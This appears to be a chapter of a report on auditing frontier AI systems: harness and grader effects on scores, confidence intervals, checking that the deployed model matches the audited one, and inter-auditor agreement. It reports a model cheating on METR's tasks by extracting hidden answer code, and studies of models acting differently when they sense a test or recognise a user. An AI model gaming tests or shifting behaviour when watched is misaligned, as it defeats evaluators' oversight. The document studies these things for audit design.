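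The headline scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. They came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives the scores for each setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
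| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize published no margins of error with these scores, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap is at least 35.9 points at every setting, while all six Provider Adapter scores are within 3.2 points of one another, though scores so close to 100% have little room to vary.

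OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that changing both settings to match OpenAI's own products raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

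ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as answering separate questions and now reports results from both. An auditor needs a common harness to compare companies, but needs conditions close to those customers have to learn what they can do with a product. Many news reports mistakenly mixed results from the two harnesses by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison.

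### Elicitation effort and compute budget

The American team's extra work on its SQuAD2.0 prompts is an example of elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do. Too little elicitation could make a dangerous system look safe in the 5% case. But if testers repeatedly adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported score, the prompts may fit those questions unusually well, making the score too high.

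Computing power also affects the score. With the Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to max raised its score from 17.5% to 62.7%. More effort didn't always help, since the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, the setting hardly changed the score. An auditor therefore can't measure the effect of reasoning effort in one harness and assume it will be the same in others.

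The budget also limits the number of attempts. If every prohibited task has a 3% chance of success on each independent attempt, a user who tries a task ten times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If the system always completes the same 3% of tasks and always refuses the others, the success rate after ten attempts is still 3%. The company therefore needs to state the number of attempts for its claim of "fewer than 5%" to be complete.

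### Automated graders and scoring rules

Few auditors can afford to have people read every transcript, so another language model often does the grading. Even a good grader can distort a low score. Suppose the true completion rate is 3%, and the grader misses one in ten real completions and wrongly counts 3% of the failed attempts as completions. The measured rate is then

0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.03 = 5.6%

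Although the grader is right almost 97% of the time, more than half the completions it reports are false, so a system that meets the 5% claim appears to break it. Missing real completions is more dangerous, because a system that breaks the claim can then appear to meet it. If the true rate is 6% and the grader misses a third of the completions, the auditor will report 4%.

An answer key can also be wrong. The Princeton researchers found that grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, penalised agents for correct answers and made them look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, the agents' confidence matched their results better in almost every case.

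A scoring rule can affect a test's result even more than a grader's mistakes. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

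GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with that harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. It calculated the result in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
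| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None stated; far outside the reliable range |

Counting cheating as success instead of failure multiplies the estimate by about 24 and takes it well outside the first interval. Counting it as failure probably underrates a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

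METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, it would have followed its usual method correctly but still misled its readers.

### The choice of tasks

The company's claim is about 400 particular tasks, but most readers will want to know about prohibited requests of that kind in general. NIST AI 800-3 calls the score on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and the expected score on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because they also depend on which questions happened to be in the test. NIST found that two models could differ significantly on the fixed questions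 without differing significantly on the wider population.

Suppose the company makes the wider claim that its system completes fewer than 5% of prohibited tasks of this kind. An auditor draws 200 tasks at random from a very large pool and runs each one once. The system completes six, or 3%. To allow for chance, the auditor can calculate a Wilson interval, which works better for rates near zero than the simpler textbook method. If the system had completed none of the 200, the simpler method would give an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 1.9%.

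With n tasks, an observed rate p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.03 and n = 200, this comes to (0.0396 ± 0.0255) / 1.0192, or about 1.4% to 6.4%. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. This one includes rates above 5%, so the result neither establishes nor refutes the claim. With 30 completions in 1,000 tasks, the rate is still 3% but the interval narrows to about 2.1% to 4.3%, which supports the claim.

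That calculation assumes 1,000 independent tasks. Test writers often produce large sets by varying a smaller number of templates, for example by asking for the same fraudulent email in the name of ten different banks. If the system refuses one version it will probably refuse the others, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated tasks. With m tasks per template and a correlation ρ between the results within a template, the effective sample size is

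n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the 1,000 tasks come from 100 templates and the correlation ρ is 0.2, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 357. The upper limit rises to about 5.3%, so the auditor can no longer support the claim. If ρ were 1, the effective sample size would be only 100.

| Test | Effective sample | 95% interval | Entirely below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 200 | 200 | 1.4% to 6.4% | No |
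| 15 of 380, the first auditor's result | 380 | 2.4% to 6.4% | No |
| 30 of 1,000, all independent | 1,000 | 2.1% to 4.3% | Yes |
| 30 of 1,000, from 100 templates | 357 | 1.7% to 5.3% | No |

The second row treats the first auditor's 380 tasks as a random sample, which they weren't. Even if they had been, 3.9% isn't low enough to establish the wider claim. At an observed rate of 3%, an auditor needs about 460 independent tasks to bring the upper limit below 5%, or about 1,280 if the tasks share templates and are correlated as in the example.

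The verdict in the last row is close and depends on the type of confidence limit used. Because the claim sets only an upper limit, an auditor could reasonably use a one-sided 95% limit, with z = 1.645. The upper limit for the template test would then be about 4.9%, and the claim would pass. It would still fail on the test with 200 tasks, where the upper limit would be 5.7%. An auditor who chose between the two methods after seeing the results could therefore decide whether the claim passed the template test.

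Running the same tasks several times reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the error from using a limited set of tasks. With n tasks and k runs of each, the standard error of the average for the wider claim is √[(B + W/k)/n], where B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance between runs of the same task. If B and W are equal in the test with 200 tasks and a 3% rate, five runs of each task reduce the standard error from 1.2 to 0.9 percentage points. More runs cannot bring it below about 0.85, because the auditor still has only 200 tasks. For a claim about those 200 tasks alone, B drops out, and five runs reduce the standard error from about 0.85 to 0.4 points. Repeating the tasks is therefore a good way to check the company's original claim, but checking the wider claim requires new tasks.

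### What NIST and the International Network ask for

None of these intervals allows for a poor prompt, a weak harness or a biased grader. The Princeton comment quotes a warning in NIST's draft guidance, *NIST AI 800-2*, that the statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format, even though they can change the results. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems.

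Under NIST's draft best practices, evaluators should write down what they want to measure and how they will use the results before they choose a test. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) lists comparability across models, relevance to real use and control of costs among the draft's principles for designing a test. Evaluators should also report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested. NIST singles out whether to allow internet access as an important decision, because a model with access may look up the answers.

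The Princeton researchers supported much of this but objected that the draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They argued that several runs per task should be a basic requirement.

The International Network's guidance builds on NIST's draft and deals more directly with the conflict between comparability and good elicitation. It separates how answers are scored from how a model produces them. Scoring should always use the same criteria and graders for every model. Prompts and settings should stay the same if the aim is to see whether a particular prompt works better for one model than another. They may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that doesn't suit a model shows little about what that model could do with a better one.

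This distinction helps with both 2026 cases. METR's difficulty was with scoring, so an auditor who compares several companies should use one rule for cheating for all of them. ARC Prize's two harnesses differ in how the model produces its moves, so the right choice depends on what the auditor wants to know.

To prevent overfitting, the Network recommends dividing the test items into separate groups. Evaluators use two to five items to explore how the model behaves, typically 70% to 80% to refine their prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final result. This protects well against overfitting, but it leaves few items for the final result when the test is small. With 400 tasks, around 100 remain. If the system completes just one of those 100, the upper Wilson limit is about 5.4%, so it would have to complete none of them for evaluators to establish the wider 5% claim.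 The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

The Network also wants evaluators to run each item several times, check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample, and document every change they make to the method. It does not say which of these an evaluator with little money should do first.

The guidance mainly covers automated tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses requests, so it does not cover the 5% claim. It also excludes tests of agents, although many of the practices apply to them, and AISI reports that the Network will focus particularly on agents in its next guidance.

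### What happened when several institutes ran the same test

The three institutes that tested Llama 3.1 in 2024 also gave it GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This time they used much the same method. All three showed the model eight worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their results still differed by more than five percentage points.

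The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the model's final answer differently and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. The scores alone would not have revealed the differences. In the 5% case, software that failed to recognise some completed tasks would make the system look safer than it is.

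A later exercise tested models in several languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the automated results looked fairly comparable across languages, with some outliers, but people who knew the languages well helped find errors in those results.

The third exercise, in 2025, was about agents. One part of it, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested two models on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, and France and South Korea also ran their own variations. Some of the public test sets used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, so a tool could respond differently each time. The teams wrote fixed tools instead, to give every agent the same conditions.

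Two other models and human annotators then graded the agents' work. The teams measured how often a model and a human disagreed about whether an agent had passed, leaving out cases the human couldn't assess. When a user asked for something harmful, an agent failed if it carried out even part of the request. Under a similar rule, the first auditor in the 5% case might have had to count the six half-finished transcripts.

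The human annotators could consult the model graders' verdicts. This probably made their work faster, but it may also have made them more likely to agree with the graders, in which case the disagreement rate understates how often the graders were wrong.

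## Is the system that was tested the system in use?

The 5% claim is about the deployed system with its safeguards on. Even if the auditor has dealt with every source of variation in the test, the 3.9% describes only the system the company connected the auditor to. Customers may be using a different version of the model, or the same version with another system prompt, weaker filters or extra tools. The company may also change these a week after the audit. The model itself may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test.

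More testing of the same kind doesn't close these gaps. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that red-teaming can expose failures in a model but can't verify that the company is serving the right one.

### Comparing the outputs of two endpoints

An endpoint is an address where software sends prompts and receives a model's answers. Two endpoints with the same model name can differ because a provider has compressed the weights to save money, trained the model further or added a hidden watermark to its text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such differences that needs only the outputs:

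1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. The auditor sends each prompt to both endpoints about ten times, with the same settings, and keeps the first 50 tokens of every answer.
3. Software compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token.
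4. It then calculates a distance, the maximum mean discrepancy: the average match within the first endpoint's answers, plus the average match within the second's, minus twice the average match between the two.
5. To see how large a distance chance alone would produce, the software mixes all the answers, deals them into two groups at random and recalculates, perhaps 1,000 times.

Suppose two answers from the same endpoint match in 12 of 50 positions on average, whether they come from the test endpoint or the customers' endpoint, but an answer from one endpoint matches an answer from the other in only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, whereas for identical models it would be close to zero. If only 8 of the 1,000 random deals give a distance of 6 or more, the auditor can conclude that the endpoints differ.

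The auditor sets the rate of false alarms, usually at 5%, but the rate of misses depends on what has changed. With ten answers per prompt, the test of Gao and colleagues detected compression and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting a mild reduction in numerical precision, from 32 bits to 16. It detected further training more than half the time after 42 steps, even when the training data was computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. It always detected the substitution of an entirely different model, except between close relatives in Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three in four.

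They then tried the test on 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies ran for Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. One company's version differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different developer's model, did. Each check cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, had co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the research before publication.

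Frontier companies seldom publish their weights, so an auditor has to collect the reference answers during the audit, from the endpoint used for the 400 tasks. The auditor later compares them with answers from an ordinary customer account. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) similarly used official endpoints to check unofficial services that claimed to offer the same closed models. On two benchmarks, the "GPT-5" sold by one service gave answers statistically distinguishable from those of the official model.

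The same paper warns that a pass doesn't certify that the company always serves the audited model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A company that recognised those prompts could send them to the audited model and everything else to a cheaper one. The auditor can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and mixing the prompts with everyday requests. Wikipedia fragments also never set off a safety filter, so two endpoints with very different filters could pass. For the 5% claim, some of the prompts should be close to what the filters block.

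A failed test shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether the system became less safe. Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. An auditor who tests monthly at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. At the 1% level, which Gao and colleagues used for the commercial endpoints, the chance is about 11%, but the test will miss more real changes.

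### Attesting a test with secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area with encrypted memory that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, about the software it has loaded. The attestation identifies each file by its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single number in the file gives a completely different hash.

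Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to tie a test result to particular weights. Their protocol suits a case like the 5% claim, where the company won't hand over its weights and an auditor may want to keep the test tasks secret:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the tasks.
2. The enclave starts from publicly available software, creates an encryption key and signs a statement covering both. The company and the auditor each check the statement.
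3. The company encrypts its weights and the auditor encrypts the code and tasks, so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
5. It signs a statement that links the hashes of the weights, code and tasks to the result, and publishes it in a public log.
6. When another enclave later loads the model for customers, it compares the hash of the weights with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed link to the audited model and its score.

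A customer could then verify that the answers come from the weights that scored 3.9%. This would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. But the attestation doesn't show that the tasks were hard enough or that the grader was right. Because the enclave releases only a single overall result, a second auditor would also have no transcripts, so the enclave would need to save encrypted transcripts for the audit file.

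The prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors because the enclaves had no access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 with the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The paper puts the ratio at 21.7, but by its own price figures that is the ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave.

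The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. The protocol can certify that the compressed model came from the uncompressed one, but testing it still doesn't test the model customers use.

Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models with and without protection on a machine with eight B200 GPUs. Protection slowed well-configured systems by 1% to 3%, and standard software with poor settings by 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, also gives low figures of under 7% for a small Llama model and close to zero for a larger one. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level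 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described GPU protection as limited to a single GPU. The B200 results show that it can now cover several GPUs in one machine, but Asad and Grunseid didn't measure systems spread over several machines, or the time needed for attestation. They also assumed that the hardware was secure.

The security of hardware enclaves is open to doubt. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) cites TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers extracted the signing keys from current chips with equipment costing under $1,000. Anyone with such a key can forge attestations. The attack requires physical access, so a company that hosted its own enclave could cheat, and Imamura recommends that a neutral third party run the machines. His prototype checks short Python programs, and he only sketches how the method would work for a language model.

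The nonprofit OpenMined has piloted evaluations in enclaves with PySyft, its open-source software for analysing data that stays under its owner's control. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), citing OpenMined's 2024 work, note that everyone involved has to be online at the same time. That is practical for a test that takes an afternoon, but not for a check that runs every night. Schnabl and colleagues considered an OpenMined effort from 2023 not general or reproducible enough.

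### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show mathematically that they did a calculation correctly, without revealing the private data in it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to show that a model with fixed, secret weights reached a stated score. Anyone can check the proof without trusting a chip maker, so an attack like TEE.fail wouldn't undermine it.

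Their method tests the model on public inputs, whereas the 400 prohibited tasks are private. The greater difficulty is speed. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. At that rate, proving one prediction for each of the 400 tasks would take more than 11 days, and a language model makes a prediction for every token it writes. Proof systems have improved since 2022, but in October 2026 Imamura still considered them impractical for work as heavy as an AI code audit on GPUs.

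### Logs and selective publication

An attestation protects a result from alteration, but somebody could still delete it or replace it with a later one. In a tamper-evident log, each new entry typically includes a hash of the previous entry. Changing or removing an old entry breaks the chain, and anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the break. Imamura describes an earlier proposal for a public ledger of this kind, which would record signed claims about software releases and reviews, and issue receipts for those claims.

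A log contains only the results that someone enters. Imamura warns that a developer may run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones, so he advises people who rely on a certificate to specify the audit they require.

That would stop a company from choosing the easiest test, but not from repeating the same one. Suppose a system has an independent 6% chance of completing each of the 400 tasks. A single run has about a 17% chance of giving a result below 5%. With five runs, the chance of at least one such result is about 61%, and the company could publish that run with a genuine attestation. To prevent this, the company would have to enter each run in the log before it starts.

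The table places each check at the assurance level where an auditor can no longer take the model's identity on trust.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open | Level | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company's written statement** | The company accepts responsibility for the version named | Whether the statement is true | AAL-1 | In use |
| **Statistical comparison of outputs** | The endpoints' answers to the chosen prompts are too similar to tell apart | Other prompts; small changes | Affordable at AAL-1, needed from AAL-2 | Usable now; researchers have applied it to commercial endpoints |
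| **Auditor's own hash of the weights on test and customer servers** | The files are identical | Whether the servers really run those files | AAL-3 | Simple, but needs access that auditors rarely get |
| **Attested test in an enclave** | Certain code gave a certain result on certain weights | Quality of the test; unpublished runs; physical attacks | AAL-4 | Prototypes for safety tests; commercial services for ordinary use |
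| **Zero-knowledge proof** | The same, without trusting a chip maker | Quality of the test; unpublished runs | AAL-4 | Research; too slow for large models |

### When the configuration changes

The weights can stay the same while the product changes. Suppose that ten days after the audit, the company relaxes a filter because customers complained about needless refusals. The hash of the weights is unchanged, but the 3.9% figure may no longer be accurate. Such changes cause configuration drift, the auditors' term for settings gradually moving away from those tested.

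Routing is especially easy to overlook. To save money, a company may send some requests to a smaller model. If that model completes 20% of the prohibited tasks and receives a tenth of the requests, the overall rate is 0.9 × 3.9% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 5.5%. The claim is then false, even though the audited model hasn't changed.

Attestation can cover settings as well as weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a commercial service from Microsoft that runs a language model in a protected virtual machine. A public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt, and customers can verify that the service complies. But an attestation covers only what the chip measured. Imamura notes that a program can load outside components when it runs, which can change without changing the program's hash.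 If a company's safety filter runs on a separate server, an attestation of the model's server doesn't cover it.

Brundage and colleagues want a finding to lapse automatically when one of its validity conditions fails. For the 5% claim, these conditions would name the weights, filter settings, tools and routing rules from the audit file. Software could check them continuously, and a major new release or a serious incident would trigger a review by the auditor. Periodic deep assessments would cover matters that change more slowly, such as governance and safety culture. The monitoring needs no new technology, because a company can already compare its settings with a list every hour. An AAL-2 auditor could agree on such a list with the company and check samples of its change records, while an AAL-3 auditor would need a direct feed from the company's systems.

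Attested certificates already lapse under one strict rule. If somebody finds a flaw in a chip's software, the chip maker can revoke that version, and every certificate issued under it then fails verification. According to Imamura, the only remedy is to repeat the computation on a repaired machine, even if the audited model has not changed.

The opposite case is harder to handle. If somebody publishes a new way to trick the model into doing prohibited tasks, the completion rate can rise even though every hash and setting is the same. So a validity condition must also cover events outside the company, and no software can check for all of those.

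### Why nobody has settled what counts as a material change

Only a material change, meaning one big enough to affect the conclusion, should cancel a finding. Otherwise, correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt would require a new audit. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for outside evaluators when a company releases a "minor update", but they don't define the term.

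The size of a change does not reliably predict its effect. Replacing thousands of lines of billing software may not affect the model's answers, while adding one sentence to the system prompt may change how the model responds to a whole class of requests. Whether a change is material also depends on the claim. An increase of one percentage point would hardly matter for a system that completes 0.5% of the prohibited tasks, but a system that completes 4.5% of them would then exceed the limit.

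Measuring the effect of each change to the system would help, but detecting a small effect takes many tasks. Suppose an update raises the true rate from 3.9% to 4.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 6,600 independent tasks for each version of the system, and the company has only 400. Running the same tasks on both versions could reduce the number needed, but an auditor would still often miss the change. Small changes can also add up. Ten updates that each add 0.2 percentage points would raise the rate by two points, although none would look material on its own.

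The parties also want different thresholds. Every lapse costs the company money and perhaps delays a product, so it has reason to call most changes minor. An auditor paid for each review has the opposite incentive.

Without an agreed threshold, an auditor can at least state in the original report which changes require retesting. A change to the weights, filters, tools or routing might suspend the 5% finding until the auditor has rerun the tasks. A change to the system prompt might require rerunning only a sample of them, and a cosmetic change might require no retesting. The auditor would also compare the current system with the audited one at fixed intervals, so that small updates couldn't accumulate unnoticed. The company would have to keep the audited version available for this comparison, as Charnock and colleagues also recommend.

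### When the model responds to who is asking

An auditor with the right weights and settings may still see unusual behaviour, because the model can detect signs of a test. In 2025 the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo couldn't rule out that the rates were low partly because the model was aware of being tested.

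One such sign is the identity of the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, puts the email address of the user's account into the text that the model receives. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with the nonprofit Transluce on whether this changes a model's behaviour. They invented or selected 280 users in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
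- invented people with the same employers as the first group
- celebrities from outside AI
- invented members of the general public

The model received each user's email address and a short note with their name and occupation. It then did four tasks unrelated to who was asking. It predicted whether it would act on its own choices in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chances of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to requests that were close to harmful. Each task had about 100 items, which were the same for every user. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 for the rest.

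The average effects were small but statistically clear. The model stated less confidence with well-known people in AI than with the general public, by 1.4 percentage points for its own behaviour and 1.5 points for the hard problems. Its grades out of 10 were also 0.11 points lower. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. On the borderline requests, it questioned her motives 7.3 points less often and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. With another public figure, it showed 14 points more suspicion and gave 13 points less help. The researchers stress that this implies nothing about the people themselves, and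 think the behaviour very likely arose by accident in training.

To see whether other models did the same, they compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell for 22 of the models, and significantly lower for 16. In a full run with all 280 users on GLM-5.2, another company's model, safety researchers again produced most of the largest effects, but Askell ranked only 45th. The effect therefore seems widespread, though an auditor can't predict which names will produce it in a given model.

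Reading the model's written reasoning would rarely have revealed any of this. In the main experiment, the reasoning mentioned a possible test in 1.5% of trials and a recognisable user in 0.8%. Some older models mentioned the user much more often, and GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases. When the researchers turned off Sonnet 5's reasoning, most of the effect on its confidence remained.

The study is limited as evidence about audits. Zhong and colleagues expanded only tasks on which a small pilot had shown an effect, and dropped others, including one in which the model judged whether another system had cheated. They mostly measured what models said in response to fixed prompts rather than how well the models performed on critical work. On average, the models also refused well-known people in AI outright about as often as anyone else, so the study doesn't show that an auditor would get a wrong completion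 rate in the 5% case.

Still, an 8-point shift in how much the model helps would be serious for a claim with a limit of 5%, and avoiding the problem takes little effort. At any assurance level, an auditor can run the tasks from accounts with ordinary names and remove employers, folder names and other clues from the test machine. Telling the model that its user is an evaluator is a bad idea, because when the researchers gave some invented Anthropic employees the job of testing Claude for misbehaviour, its reasoning discussed being evaluated in up to 48% of responses.

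An AAL-2 auditor, who is expected to check for deliberate underperformance, could also send the same tasks under several identities and compare the results. Auditors who use a language model as a grader need a similar check, because the grades in the study also depended on the user. Detailed grading instructions removed that difference in three of the four versions the researchers tried.

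## Would two auditors reach the same conclusion?

Two competent auditors can draw different conclusions from the same test results, documents and interviews. In the 5% case, the verdict depended on whether six half-finished transcripts counted. An AAL-2 audit of a whole company involves many judgements like that, including some about things that have no score, such as whether managers listen to warnings.

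### Why the same evidence can support two opinions

Two auditors may reach different conclusions because they apply different criteria. Stelling and colleagues scored AI companies' published safety policies and gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project that grades AI companies on safety, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. Both results may be correct. Stelling and colleagues counted only explicit commitments in the policies, and Meta's policy makes more of them about modelling risks and monitoring released models. Other assessments also consider evidence such as safety research and the documents that accompany new models.

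Two auditors who agree on the evidence and every score can still rank companies differently if they weight the criteria differently. Stelling and colleagues gave equal weight to four areas, and Anthropic beat OpenAI by 34% to 33%, mainly because it scored much higher on governance. If governance counted half as much as each of the other areas, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 32%.

Auditors can also use different thresholds. Suppose two auditors examine the same 100 release decisions and find that managers skipped a required step in seven. An auditor who tolerates errors in 5% of cases will fail the control, and one who tolerates 10% will pass it. If neither states their threshold, readers can't tell that the auditors agree about the facts.

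Finally, an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to read doubtful evidence generously. Brundage and colleagues note that this bias may be unconscious. Companies can exploit it without bribes or threats through opinion shopping, which means looking for an auditor who is likely to be lenient. Clearer criteria can reduce honest disagreement, but they do much less about an auditor who wants to please the client.

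### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two auditors give the same verdict. Suppose they independently rate the same 50 safety controls as pass or fail:

| | Auditor B passes | Auditor B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditor A passes** | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| **Auditor A fails** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 44 | 6 | 50 |

The two auditors agree on 42 of the 50 controls, or 84%. But each passes 88% of the controls, so they would often agree even if they chose their verdicts at random at that rate. Both would pass a control with probability 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.7744, and both would fail it with probability 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144. They would therefore agree by chance on about 79% of the controls.

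A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement pₒ and chance agreement pₑ,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.84 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888) ≈ 0.24

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance would produce. These auditors achieved only about a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance. They agreed least about failures, which readers probably care about most. Auditor B confirmed only two of the six failures that Auditor A found.

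Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If both auditors had passed 21 controls, both had failed another 21, and they had disagreed on the other eight, with each passing four, raw agreement would still be 84%, but kappa would be 0.68. A low kappa at a well-run company may partly reflect how rare failures are, so auditors should publish the full table alongside kappa. Fifty controls are also too few to estimate kappa precisely. A common approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.24 to 0.72 for the kappa of 0.24.

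Many audits use grades instead of pass or fail. For these, weighted kappa counts a disagreement of one grade as less serious than a disagreement of three. On a four-point scale, linear weights count the smaller disagreement as a third of the larger one, and quadratic weights count it as a ninth.

The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven mechanisms for governing AI. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. The raters' instructions had specified quadratic weights before anyone compared the ratings, so the researchers could not pick the most flattering figure afterwards. Even so, changing a single rating would have moved the result by about 0.13.

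### How closely do AI auditors agree?

Nobody appears to have published a study in which two auditors independently examined the same frontier AI company. Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking inter-rater reliability (how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence) as a measure of audit quality. Stelling and colleagues made 780 judgements that could have provided some data on this, but one researcher scored each item first and others then reviewed the scores until few disagreements remained. This process probably made the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show how often independent scorers would have agreed.

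The closest evidence is much narrower. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors graded 30 instances of security controls from 0 to 3, using two frozen snapshots as evidence. They gave the same grade in 60% of cases and were within one grade of each other in 96.7%. Kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights.

Most of the disagreements arose because the documentation described a control, such as scanning code for weaknesses, but the snapshot contained no separate evidence that the control was enforced. One assessor might give credit for the stated intention while the other wanted proof. The same problem would arise in a frontier AI audit if a policy required a manager to approve each release but the auditor found no signed approvals. Specifying in each criterion what evidence is acceptable would prevent many of these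 disagreements.

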